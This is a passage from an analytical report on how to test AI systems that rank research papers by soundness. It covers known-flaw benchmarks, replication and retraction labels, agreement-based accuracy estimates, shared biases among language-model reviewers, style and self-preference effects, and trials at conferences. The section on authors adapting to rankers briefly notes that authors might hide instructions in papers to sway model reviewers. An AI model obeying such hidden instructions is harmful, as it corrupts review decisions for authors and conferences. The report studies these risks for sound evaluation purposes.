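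Every model did worse when it scored each design separately. Opus 5 gave the sound design the higher score in 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Kurate found the reverse: direct scores agreed with reviewers better than pairwise comparisons did. But two versions of one design differ only at the flaw, so seeing them together shows the model where to look. Comparing two real papers doesn't reveal a flaw this way, so the 69% is a better guide than the side-by-side result to how well a model would rank papers by soundness.

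The models' mistakes were systematic. The models often identified the flaw but judged it acceptable because the flawed design followed common practice or gave more detail. Testing models on known flaws can reveal this preference for conventional, detailed work even if peer reviewers share it.

Another way to rank papers is by how many problems a reviewing system finds in them. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, the system made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. However, they had picked the stronger and weaker papers from opposite extremes of citations, conference decisions and review scores. The result therefore mainly shows that comment counts agree with measures that peer review produces or influences.

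### Replications

A replication repeats a study, usually with new data. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) uses 402 replication outcomes from the social and behavioural sciences. Of these, 313 come from five earlier projects, including the Reproducibility Project: Psychology and the two Many Labs projects. The other 89 come from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The researchers trained algorithmic agents on all 402 outcomes. The agents then joined people in forecasting markets on 30 further SCORE outcomes, which were unpublished at the time, so the participants could not look them up.

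Unpublished outcomes avoid contamination, but 30 is too few to compare a model with human forecasters. If a forecaster is right 70% of the time, the standard error on 30 outcomes is about 8 percentage points. Distinguishing a model that is right 70% of the time from people who are right 60% of the time would take roughly 360 outcomes if their mistakes are unrelated, which is nearly as many as the whole training set contains.

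A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong. Suppose half of the original findings are real, and a replication has a 90% chance of confirming a real effect and a 2.5% chance of confirming a false one. Then about 9% of failed replications would be of real effects. These errors make every forecaster look less accurate, but they shouldn't favour a model over reviewers, because the new data didn't exist when either judged the paper.

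*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had language models reanalyse the existing data from 180 SCORE studies, five times each, and compared the results with the original effects and conclusions. For 169 studies, at least one run gave a usable effect size. This tests whether a model can repeat an analysis, not whether it can tell from a paper's text that the finding will hold up. Reanalysis is cheaper than collecting new data, so the method could supply labels for many more papers, but a model that ranks the papers might make some of the same mistakes as the model that labelled them.

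### Retractions

Retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, is a poor label for unsound research because the reasons for it vary so much. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined the notices for 12,651 papers and found errors or unreliable results mentioned for 27%, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review for 22%, image problems for 17%, and plagiarism for 11%. In *Retractions Revisited* (2026), language models classed 1,540 of 16,663 notices (9%) as fraud.

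Researchers should sort retractions by reason before using them to validate a ranking. A plagiarised paper may be sound, and a model might rank many retracted papers near the bottom by detecting the formulaic prose of paper mills rather than any scientific error.

Retractions are also rare and often late. If 2 papers in 1,000 are eventually retracted, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 20, and any whose problems have not yet been discovered would be counted as sound.

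Retractions depend on which papers people check. Suppose 5% of prominent papers and 5% of obscure ones have a fatal flaw, but critics examine 20% of the prominent papers and 2% of the obscure ones. If critics find every fatal flaw in the papers they examine and journals act on every finding, journals will retract 1% of the prominent papers and 0.1% of the obscure ones. A ranking that favoured prominent papers would look bad at detecting flaws, even though fatal flaws are equally common in both groups.

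Contamination is also a problem, because retracted papers can be in a model's training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that about a third of the 38,422 retracted papers it searched for are in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models. A model may have learned from these papers as if they were sound, or its training data may have included information about their retraction. Later papers that cite retracted work may not correct a model that learned it as sound, since 53% of a random sample of 400 retracted papers were cited at least a year after their retraction.

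### A perfect ranking by soundness

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, 300 of which have a fatal flaw. A ranking that put all 300 at the bottom and ordered the 700 sound papers at random would get a perfect score on any test based on known errors.

Compare it with an ideal ranking that also puts the flawed papers last but orders the sound ones by importance. If a share f of the papers is flawed, and the two rankings order papers independently within each group, their rank correlation is about

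3f(1 − f)

With f = 0.3 the correlation is 0.63, although the first ranking contains no information about importance. If the conference accepts the top 270 papers in that ranking, it avoids every flawed one but gets only about 104 of the 270 most important sound papers, compared with 73 if it chose at random from all 1,000. If only 5% of the papers were flawed, the correlation would fall to 0.14.

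Known errors can therefore validate a ranking by soundness but not one by importance or novelty. They are a better test of a triage tool than conference decisions are, because reviewers also reject papers for reasons other than errors. Evidence about one property may be weak evidence about another. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which ratings of a method's novelty correlated at −0.06 with how well the method worked.

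Computer-checked proofs give the strongest evidence of correctness. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the stated assumptions. Once someone has confirmed that the formal statement means what the paper says, the theorem's correctness no longer depends on any reviewer's opinion. But the checker accepts proofs of trivial identities as well as famous conjectures, so ranking papers that all have checked proofs would require other evidence of which theorems matter.

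## Can a ranking be tested without any measure of quality?

Known errors and replications take a lot of work to collect, and most papers have neither. Testing a ranking without measuring the papers' quality would take much less work. Researchers have tried this by checking whether independent judges agree, and by changing something irrelevant about a paper, such as its style, to see whether its score stays the same.

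### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Doctors often have to assess a new diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of several doctors who assessed the same patients, without knowing the right answers. The procedure can start by treating the majority opinion on each patient as the provisional answer. It measures how often each doctor disagrees with those answers, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the more accurate doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

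In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers run both on two groups of people with different rates of disease. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024), which applies their method to computer classifiers, explains that one group is too few because its disease rate is unknown. Two tests on one group produce four combinations of results, and so three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each test and the disease rate. A second group adds three proportions and only one unknown, provided the tests' error rates are the same in both groups.

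Both methods assume that judges' errors are independent given the truth. If a paper is flawed, knowing that one judge missed the flaw must not help predict whether another judge missed it.

In the simplest case, each judge labels papers as sound or flawed and is equally accurate on both kinds. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If judge i is right with probability a_i and judge j with probability a_j, and their errors are independent, then

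2 × agreement − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of papers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% produce exactly these figures, and the only other solution has all three judges wrong most of the time. So we can estimate their accuracy without checking any of the papers.

Now suppose the judges are three language models, and a fifth of the papers have a style that fools all of them. On the other papers, each model is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A human expert, whom the style does not fool, is right about 80% of papers of either kind. Each pair of models then agrees on 86% of papers, and the expert agrees with each model on 63%. The formula gives these estimates:

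| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each language model | 72% | 92% |
| Human expert | 80% | 66% |

The method makes the expert look much worse than the models, even though the expert is the better judge. Because the models make the same mistakes, it treats those mistakes as correct answers and counts the expert's correct answers on the same papers as errors.

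The expert's verdicts suggest that the errors are not independent. If they were, the expert should side with the models slightly more often when all three agree than when they split two to one. In this example, the expert sides with unanimous models 65% of the time and with a two-to-one majority 74% of the time. The models' verdicts alone would not reveal the problem, because they fit the assumption of independence perfectly. The expert's verdicts would not reveal it either if the same style had misled the expert.

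*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) calls the independence assumption "rather questionable" in many practical situations. Statisticians have developed models that allow some dependence between tests, and *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) examines such models in simulations. But allowing dependence requires more data. Three judges produce seven independent proportions, and the basic method already has seven unknowns, so those proportions can't also be used to estimate how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. Adding judges helps if only some of them share a bias, but a bias shared by all of them can't be distinguished from true quality.

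### Rewarding judges for predicting each other

Peer prediction is a way to get honest answers to questions that nobody can check. It rewards people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. Srinivasan and Morgenstern designed a version for conferences. Reviewer Y predicts the score that reviewer Z will give a paper, sees reviewer X's score, and revises the prediction. X's reward depends on how much the revision improves the prediction. Suppose Y first gives a 50% chance that Z's score will be high, then raises this to 70% after seeing X's score. If Z's score is high, X earns ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34 points. If it is low, X loses 0.51 points. If 70% is the correct probability, X earns 0.08 points on average. If X had picked a score at random, Y would have learned nothing from it and X would have earned nothing.

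Srinivasan and Morgenstern prove that reviewers do best by being honest and making an effort if everyone else does too. But if the other reviewers all scored papers by how fashionable their topics were, a reviewer would earn the most by doing the same. The method can therefore discourage laziness and lying, but not a taste that all the reviewers share.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to written reviews. Its measure, GEM, scores a review by how much it helps to predict another review of the same paper. A small language model, Llama-3.1 8B, estimates the probability of the other review's text with and without the scored review as context. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a review that makes the other one three times as probable scores ln 3, or about 1.1. The average score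 over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews, which is how much one set reveals about the other. GPT-4o rewrites both reviews in a standard style before they are scored, so that similar phrasing doesn't raise the score. A variant, GEM-S, also gives Llama the paper's abstract in both cases, so repeating the abstract adds little to a review's score.

GEM-S scores for about 180 reviews of student project proposals had a rank correlation of 0.48 with an instructor's grades of the reviews. When GPT-4o graded the reviews directly, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.54, but its grades were easier to inflate. When Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews of ICLR 2023 papers with fake ones based only on the abstracts, GPT-4o's grades rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while GEM-S scores fell by 0.57.

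GEM assumes that the two reviews are independent given the paper, which is easier to satisfy than independence given the paper's quality. If two reviewers like a paper because it is polished, their errors about its quality are correlated, which violates Dawid and Skene's assumption. GEM's assumption still holds because the polish is part of the paper. However, a high GEM score shows only that a review contains information about what other reviewers write. In the earlier example, machine A detected only quality and machine B detected only shared taste, and both correlated with reviewers at 0.48. If the scores follow bell curves, both machines share the same amount of information with the reviewers (0.13 on the logarithmic scale above), so a measure of this kind can't distinguish them.

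Several large models scored higher than human reviewers on GEM. But human reviewers scored highest when Xu and colleagues also supplied a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do well partly by repeating such points, which human reviewers often leave out. They also warn that the method needs reference reviews with original human content. If GPT-4o wrote every reference review, it would unfairly earn the highest score. This is already a practical concern at ICLR, where about a fifth of the 2026 reviews appear to be fully AI-generated.

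### Judging the judges by their consistency

When several language models compare papers in pairs, a developer has to decide how much weight to give each model. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate this from the comparisons alone. Their method, BT-sigma, adds a number σ_k for each judge k to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)/σ_k))

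The lower a judge's σ, the more consistently it prefers the stronger of two items. If one item's strength is 1 higher than another's, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the stronger item 88% of the time, and a judge with σ = 2 prefers it only 62% of the time. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and the σ values together, and judges with a low σ have more influence on the final order. The procedure uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. Developers of closed models often don't reveal these, so Qian and colleagues used eight small open-weight models.

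The method was tested on news summaries and chat replies, not on research papers. On the summaries, it raised the correlation with human scores from 0.494 with equal weights to 0.505. Judges with a low σ tended to agree better with people (a correlation of 0.72 across the eight judges). They also tended to produce fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A (a correlation of 0.90).

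Consistency was a useful guide here, partly because the least consistent models included some that were close to guessing. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate. A program that always preferred the paper with the longer title would produce no cycles (apart from ties in length), whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three papers. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without a known answer their method can't distinguish "a consistent biased majority from a correct minority".

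Better weighting of the judges does not remove this limit. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also estimates the reliability of each judge, and *AGORA* (2026) extends a related method from ratings to pairwise comparisons. In its tests, *AGORA* matched or beat a Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability for each judge, with a gain of at most 0.014 in rank correlation. These methods help when some judges are noisier than others, but they cannot correct a bias that all the judges share, because no judge without that bias is available to be given more weight.

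### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Baumann and colleagues' data suggest that language models are far from independent judges. On 60 ICLR 2026 papers, scores from AI reviewers (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5) correlated at 0.49, while scores from two human reviewers correlated at 0.14. AI and human scores correlated at 0.15 overall (0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Claude).

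A correlation of 0.49 between the models is not excessive in itself, although Baumann and colleagues describe it that way. Two accurate judges would agree even more. Noise in the human scores also partly explains the models' low correlation with them.

The three-measure formula from the discussion of circularity gives a better test. If GPT-5.1, Claude and a human reviewer had only quality in common, GPT-5.1's correlation with quality would be

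√(0.49 × 0.26 / 0.12) = 1.03

If the two models shared only what they also share with human reviewers, the three correlations with human scores (0.26, 0.12 and 0.14) imply that the models would correlate with each other at about 0.2. The observed correlation is 0.49, more than twice that. Chance could explain part of the gap, since with 60 papers the 95% interval around 0.49 runs from about 0.27 to 0.66. Any remaining gap must come from something the models share with each other but not with human reviewers.

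That might be a bias, or it might be something true that reviewers overlook. If both models gave lower scores for weak statistics that most reviewers missed, their scores would show the same pattern as if both favored long papers. Baumann and colleagues think shared biases from training are the more likely explanation, but settling the question would require an independent measure of quality, which agreement among models was supposed to replace.

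The text of the AI reviews was also unusually similar. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were. When they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, two human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.66, and two AI reviews 0.84. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrase in a sample of human or human-edited ICLR reviews appeared in 0.5% of those reviews.

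Much of this similarity may come from the set-up, because both models followed the same instructions. Among fully AI-generated reviews that people submitted to ICLR, where the instructions presumably varied, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%. AI-generated reviews of different papers were still slightly more alike than other reviews (0.486 against 0.467). Similar wording also doesn't prove similar judgement. A developer who wants several models to check each other should at least give them different instructions and measure how much their agreement falls.

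### Scattered errors and shared errors

A formula makes precise Baumann and colleagues' argument that scattered human errors partly cancel out in a committee, while errors that models share do not. If k judges have equally large errors, and any two judges' errors correlate at c, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error to a fraction

c + (1 − c)/k

of a single judge's. For four judges with independent errors, the fraction is 0.25. For four judges whose errors correlate at 0.4, it is 0.55, and however many more of them a conference adds, it never falls below 0.4. Four independent judges would therefore beat a thousand of these, unless the thousand were individually much more accurate.

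Human reviewers may share biases too, but the correlation between their scores limits how much these biases can affect a single score. Across all ICLR 2026 papers that correlation was 0.18, so everything reviewers have in common, including any shared bias, accounts for only about 18% of the variation in one reviewer's scores.

But averaging more reviews does not remove the part their scores have in common, and the same is true of models, whose common part is larger. Neither correlation shows how much of the common part reflects quality. Baumann and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason not to count five agreeing models as five independent judgments, but it doesn't show that people are less biased than models. Baumann and colleagues also point out that without a known answer, nobody can tell whether AI is less biased or biased in a different way.

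### Changing things that should not matter

Some tests avoid the problem of shared bias by checking whether a model judges the same paper the same way in slightly different circumstances. The simplest test is to repeat the same request. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had language models review 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing platform for leading conferences on language technology. They ran four open-weight models three times with each set of instructions. The three scores for a paper differed in 40.5% of cases, and in 22.1% they were more than half a point apart on a scale from 1 to 5.

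Averaging several runs can largely remove this kind of instability, but it doesn't reduce sensitivity to the instructions, which was a bigger problem. For accepted papers, the average gap between GPT-5.4-mini's scores and the mean human score was 0.58 points with the best of five sets of instructions and 0.88 across all five. No set worked best for every model, or even for the same model on both accepted and rejected papers. A developer could choose the best instructions by comparing the results with human scores, but the test would then depend on peer review again.

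Pairwise rankings should also not depend on which paper comes first. Suppose a model gives paper A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, but gives B a 60% chance when B comes first. Qian and colleagues average the two answers, which here gives A a 55% chance. Averaging removes a general preference for whichever paper comes first and shows how weak the model's real preference is.

Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average after papers were rewritten, which suggests that model scores are also sensitive to style. However, when they inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found that one had gained a section of made-up results, though most of the changes were stylistic. Hatzel and colleagues likewise point out that the rewriting instructions did not rule out changes to a paper's substance.

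Hatzel and colleagues therefore ran a version that allowed only superficial edits, and they included a control group of unedited papers.

| Change in score | Superficial edits | No edits |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 36% | 27% |
| The same | 42% | 45% |
| Lower | 22% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of the papers after editing, but most of those might have risen anyway, so a control group is needed to isolate the effect of editing. The difference between the columns is the effect of style, which is real but small (0.2 standard deviations). One model, Qwen3.6-35B, both edited and scored the papers, so the result may not apply to other models.

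How much the rise in scores varies between papers matters more to a ranking than the average rise. If rewriting added exactly 0.45 points to every paper, the order would stay the same. The order can change if some papers gain more than others, or if only some authors have their papers rewritten. Hatzel and colleagues say the best way to test whether the edits are real improvements would be to also have people review both versions. If those readers didn't know which version they were reading and found the edited papers no better, the rise in model scores would be unjustified.

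### Do models prefer machine-written papers?

A model that favours text like its own would penalise authors who write without its help. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference, and a revised version uses models from 2026. Li and colleagues took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had language models write a paper on the same topic as each one. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed both sets. All three gave the machine-written papers higher average scores, by 0.33, 0.17 and 0.14 points respectively. Many papers scored close to the acceptance threshold that Li and colleagues set, so these small gaps led to larger differences in the share of papers above it. That share was 9 percentage points higher for machine-written papers with GPT-5.5 as reviewer, and 22 and 24 points higher with the other two.

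Li and colleagues asked two people with graduate training in computer science to judge the 15 pairs in which the models had most strongly favoured the machine-written paper. The judges, who weren't told who had written the papers, chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

Seventeen judgements favoured the human-written paper and 10 favoured the machine-written one, which is too few judgements to show that people prefer human-written papers. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. The judgements are better evidence that people don't share the models' strong preference, since only a third of them agreed with the models. Li and colleagues chose the pairs on which the models were most likely to have overrated the machine-written paper, so the disagreement is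 probably smaller across all 100 pairs.

To save money, Li and colleagues had a language model predict the results of the experiments in the machine-written papers instead of running them. They capped the predicted improvements at those in the matching human paper, so that the machine-written papers wouldn't win by reporting better numbers. The predicted results were worthless as evidence about the world, but a reviewer who saw only the paper had no sure way of knowing that the experiments hadn't been run. The higher scores therefore don't prove that the models overlooked something visible in the papers.

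Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They classified a text as model-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a language model had produced more than 15% of it. At ICLR, model-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, which looks like favouritism.

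However, model-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, and model-assisted reviews gave weak papers higher scores than other reviews did, whether or not a model had helped write the paper. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the extra points that model-assisted reviews gave to model-assisted papers fell from 0.38 to 0.10, which could be chance. They then grouped papers by quality, using the score from one human review they had set aside, and found no significant favouritism in any group.

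A single review is a noisy measure of quality, but here the noise makes their conclusion safer. Within each group, the model-assisted papers probably remained somewhat weaker, so general leniency toward weak papers should still have looked like favouritism. The groups were small, though, with between 29 and 173 model-assisted papers, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The reviewers in the study used language models for help and may have corrected the models' preferences. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write whole reviews, nearly all its scores were 6 or 7, similar to the bunching other studies found with GPT-4o-mini.

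These studies show that a test for favouritism needs some control for quality. Tests that repeat the question, swap the order or edit the style compare a paper with itself or a near copy. But when a machine-written paper is compared with a human-written one on the same topic, one may be better. Li and colleagues used human judges to check this, and Sharma and colleagues used human reviewers, so both studies depend on the human judgement that the test was meant to avoid.

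The most direct solution is to compare two versions of the same paper. Li and colleagues did this too, and found that human-written papers scored an average of 5.69 before a language model polished 40% of the text and 5.94 afterward. But this again tests style, and doesn't show how a model would treat research that a machine carried out.

### Why passing these tests is not enough

A ranking by title length is reliable but not valid, yet it would pass nearly all of these tests. Repeating the run, reordering the papers or editing the text below the title would not change it. It also would not favour machine-written papers if their titles were of ordinary length. A ranking by how fashionable each paper's topic is would do almost as well, and would also agree with any reviewers who like fashionable topics.

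Failing a test is more informative than passing one, because it shows that part of the score comes from something other than quality. Suppose 20% of the variation in a model's scores comes from differences between runs and 10% from style, and neither is related to quality. Then at most 70% can reflect quality, and the scores' correlation with quality cannot exceed √0.7, or about 0.84. If careful researchers also tend to write well, style is partly related to quality and the limit is higher.

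How much a failed test matters depends on the size of the failure and whether the developer can fix it. A ranking that varies between runs may still be the best one available after the runs are averaged. A large effect of style on soundness scores is a serious fault, because averaging won't remove it. Each new test can find another part of the score that doesn't reflect quality, which lowers the upper limit on the ranking's correlation with quality. But these tests can't show what the rest of the score measures. A ranking that passed them all would have an upper limit of 1, but its actual correlation with quality could still be zero.

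## What happens to the evidence once model rankings are in use?

Once a conference or a popular website uses a model ranking, the ranking affects reviewers, readers or authors. The tests described so far assume it doesn't. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a blog post, argues that checks built into the review system "stop being neutral diagnostics and become policy levers". People's responses to these checks change the reviews, citations and papers that researchers need to test the ranking.

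### Reviews that language models wrote

Many reviewers already use language models to write their reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a detector on the 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews and labelled 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated. Over half of the reviews showed some AI involvement, such as editing. Oderbolz and Hafner validated Kurate against scores from the same conference.

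Emi works for Pangram, the company that makes the detector. He ran it on ICLR 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT, and it labelled none of them as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues tested whether the detector misses AI-written reviews. They searched 159,775 comments by ICLR 2026 authors and found 58 accusations that a specific review was AI-written. The detector had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. Authors probably notice the most blatant cases, so the detector may miss more of the subtle ones.

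Reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished are harder to classify. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which five detectors often classed such reviews as AI-written. The reviewer may still have chosen the score on a polished review, so models may have chosen fewer than 21% of the scores.

Baumann and colleagues' correlations allow a rough estimate of how much AI-written reviews inflate a ranking's agreement with reviewers. In their data, a model's scores correlated at 0.15 with a human reviewer's and at 0.49 with another model's. Suppose a ranking behaves like one of these models. If 21% of reviews are AI-written, its correlation with a randomly chosen review rises from 0.15 to 0.79 × 0.15 + 0.21 × 0.49, or 0.22. If a ranking correlates with single reviews at c, and two reviews of the same paper correlate at p, the ranking's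 correlation with the average of four reviews is

2c / √(1 + 3p)

Baumann and colleagues put p at 0.18, and mixing in AI-written reviews hardly changes it. The ranking's correlation with the average therefore rises from 0.24 to 0.36.

The increase would be smaller under other plausible assumptions. The 0.49 comes from two models that followed the same instructions, while reviewers presumably used many different prompts. Sharma and colleagues also found that scores in fully AI-generated reviews bunch together, so they affect the order of the averages less.

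| AI-written reviews | Ranking's correlation with the average of four reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| 21%, correlating with the ranking at 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 21%, correlating with the ranking at 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 21%, correlating at 0.49 but with half the spread of human scores | 0.30 |
| 21%, correlating at 0.32 and with half the spread | 0.27 |

However, the starting figure of 0.15 may itself overstate how much the models agree with people. Baumann and colleagues compared the models with 238 "human" scores on 60 papers. That is about four per paper, which is as many reviews as ICLR papers received in total, so they seem to have counted AI-written reviews as human.

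AI-written reviews can't explain most of Kurate's correlation of 0.65, but they could explain part of it. Oderbolz and Hafner could check this using the labels Emi published. They would recalculate the correlation without the reviews labelled as AI-generated, then recalculate it with the same number of reviews removed at random instead, because averages of fewer reviews are noisier. The check would also show how often the "human reviewer" in their benchmark was really a language model.

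### Rankings that cause the citations they predict

Nobody can read thousands of new papers, so readers of a public ranking will start at the top, and some will cite what they find there. The ranking therefore advertises its top papers, and *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier work showing that advertising affects citations.

The effect could make a worthless ranking look useful. Suppose a website orders papers at random, and a place in its top tenth doubles a paper's citations. If the natural logarithm of citations would otherwise have a standard deviation of 1.2, the correlation between being in the top tenth and the logarithm of citations will be 0.17. That is about as high as the correlation Cortes and Lawrence found for NeurIPS reviewers' judgements of a paper's potential impact.

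QED Science's list of 574 biology preprints may already be affecting how often those preprints are cited. Citations from before the list came out in June 2026 are unaffected, but later ones partly reflect the publicity. Researchers could estimate the effect of the publicity by comparing preprints that narrowly made the list with those that narrowly missed it, because their scores are almost equal.

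The problem gets worse if developers train new models on these citations, as Scientific Judge and ReviewGuard were trained on earlier citations. A new model would partly learn what the old ranking had recommended. If the old ranking were still in use, the new model would then appear to recognise good papers when tested on fresh citations.

### Authors who write for the ranker

In *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing* (May 2025), the machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder argued that checking a model's reviews against human ones is not enough, because authors will change their behaviour once the model affects decisions. Some will cheat, for instance by hiding instructions in a paper or testing huge numbers of paraphrases until one scores well. He worries more about ordinary researchers who learn which questions and methods the model rates highly and choose their projects accordingly.

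Wilder illustrates the incentive with a borderline paper that needs two positive reviews out of three. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of liking the paper, its chance of acceptance is also 50%. If a language model replaces one reviewer and the author knows that its review will be positive, only one of the other two reviewers has to like the paper, and the chance of acceptance rises to 75%. If the author knows that the model's review will be negative, both of the others have to like the paper, and the chance falls to 25%. Human reviewers don't create this incentive, because authors don't know who will review their paper, whereas the model reviews every paper.

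As a result, a correlation measured before a ranking comes into use may not hold afterwards. In the earlier example, machine A's scores correlate with quality at 0.8. Suppose authors discover a way of writing that raises a paper's score by one standard deviation without improving the paper. If a random half of them use it, the correlation falls to 0.72. If only authors with below-average papers use it, because they have the most to gain, the correlation falls to 0.51.

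Baumann and colleagues raised AI reviewers' scores by rewriting papers, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. The rewriting also made the papers' abstracts and introductions 6.5% more similar to each other. The 6.5% figure measures only writing, so it doesn't show that researchers would also converge on the same topics.

Some of the changes that authors make in response to models improve their papers. ICML reports that Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline. If a model finds an error in a proof and the author corrects it, the paper deserves a higher rank. But a study that uses such papers can no longer assume that their authors wrote them without a model's advice.

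Wilder's main concern is that many papers would have to satisfy one model's preferences. At present, a paper with a 27% chance at each of three conferences has a 61% chance of getting into at least one, if their decisions are independent. If all three used the same ranking and the same cut-off, a paper ranked below the cut-off would be rejected by all three. Publication elsewhere would then no longer be a second opinion. This would undermine tests like ReviewGuard's, which use rejected papers that other venues later published.

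A little over a year after his first essay, Wilder wrote in *What's next for machine learning peer review?* that language models now judge soundness better than the average conference review does. He thinks better models do nothing to solve the problem of a single taste, and he sees some value in the randomness of human review because it gives unusual ideas a chance. He proposes that models certify which papers are sound, and that researchers train many competing recommendation systems on their own tastes. Readers would subscribe to the ones they trust.

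This division also makes validation easier. Researchers can test a certificate of soundness against known errors, and they can judge whether a system trained on their taste picks papers they like. But Wilder wants to credit people whose systems identify papers that later become influential. A system with many subscribers could earn them that credit by making the papers it picks influential, so the self-fulfilling effect would return.

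### What conference trials have measured

A randomised trial can show the effects of using a language model. Conferences have begun to run such trials, but mostly to test whether AI improves written reviews.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a randomized experiment at ICLR 2025. They divided the submissions at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would get feedback. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, checked reviews for vague criticisms, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, and privately sent reviewers suggested changes. It cost about 50 cents per review. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews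 more informative than the originals.

According to NeurIPS, the organisers of its 2026 conference randomly assign each participating reviewer to one of three conditions for each paper: no assistance, a language model with minimal guidance, or a language model with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. Both reviewers and authors must consent.

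EMNLP 2026, a leading conference on language technology, keeps AI reviews out of its acceptance decisions. Authors who opt in see the AI reviews only after they have replied to the human ones, according to Baumann and colleagues. An anonymous survey then compares how useful and accurate the AI reviews were (UT Austin, *Study Details*, 2026). Neither NeurIPS nor EMNLP appears to have published results by early December 2026.

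A model could do well in all these trials and still rank papers badly, because the trials don't measure what happens to the papers afterwards. A clear, polite review can come with a score that is far too high. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of review quality, because area chairs in Kim and colleagues' study of ICML 2026 gave higher ratings to longer reviews. Reviews of papers under a policy that allowed limited AI use were longer and got slightly higher ratings, but adjusting for length halved the difference.

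### Sealed rankings

The simplest way to keep a ranking from affecting its own test is to hide it until the outcomes are known. A developer would rank all of a conference's submissions on the day of the deadline and give the file to someone independent. The developer would also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that reveals nothing about the ranking but would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

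This would rule out memorised outcomes and self-fulfilling citations. It would also stop developers from trying several rankings and reporting the best, if they named one main ranking in advance. Acceptance would still affect citations, and models would still share some of readers' tastes.

If scoring a paper costs about as much as generating feedback on a review did for Thakkar and colleagues, ranking all 19,525 ICLR 2026 submissions would cost about $10,000. The wait for citations is a bigger problem. Papers from a 2027 conference won't have five years of citations until 2032, and developers will have long since replaced the model that ranked them. New expert panels and searches for errors could test the rankings within months.

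The ethical difficulties are fairly small, though a conference with confidential submissions would need authors' permission and a system that keeps papers private. The organisers would also have to decide in advance what to do if the model found a serious error, since sealing the ranking could hide the error from the committee.

None of the trials at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or EMNLP described here included a sealed ranking. EMNLP's comes close because its AI reviews don't influence decisions, and adding a sealed score for each paper would take little extra work. But authors have no reason to write for a ranking that nobody uses, so a sealed trial can't show how well a ranking works after authors have adapted to it.

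### Keeping some reviews human

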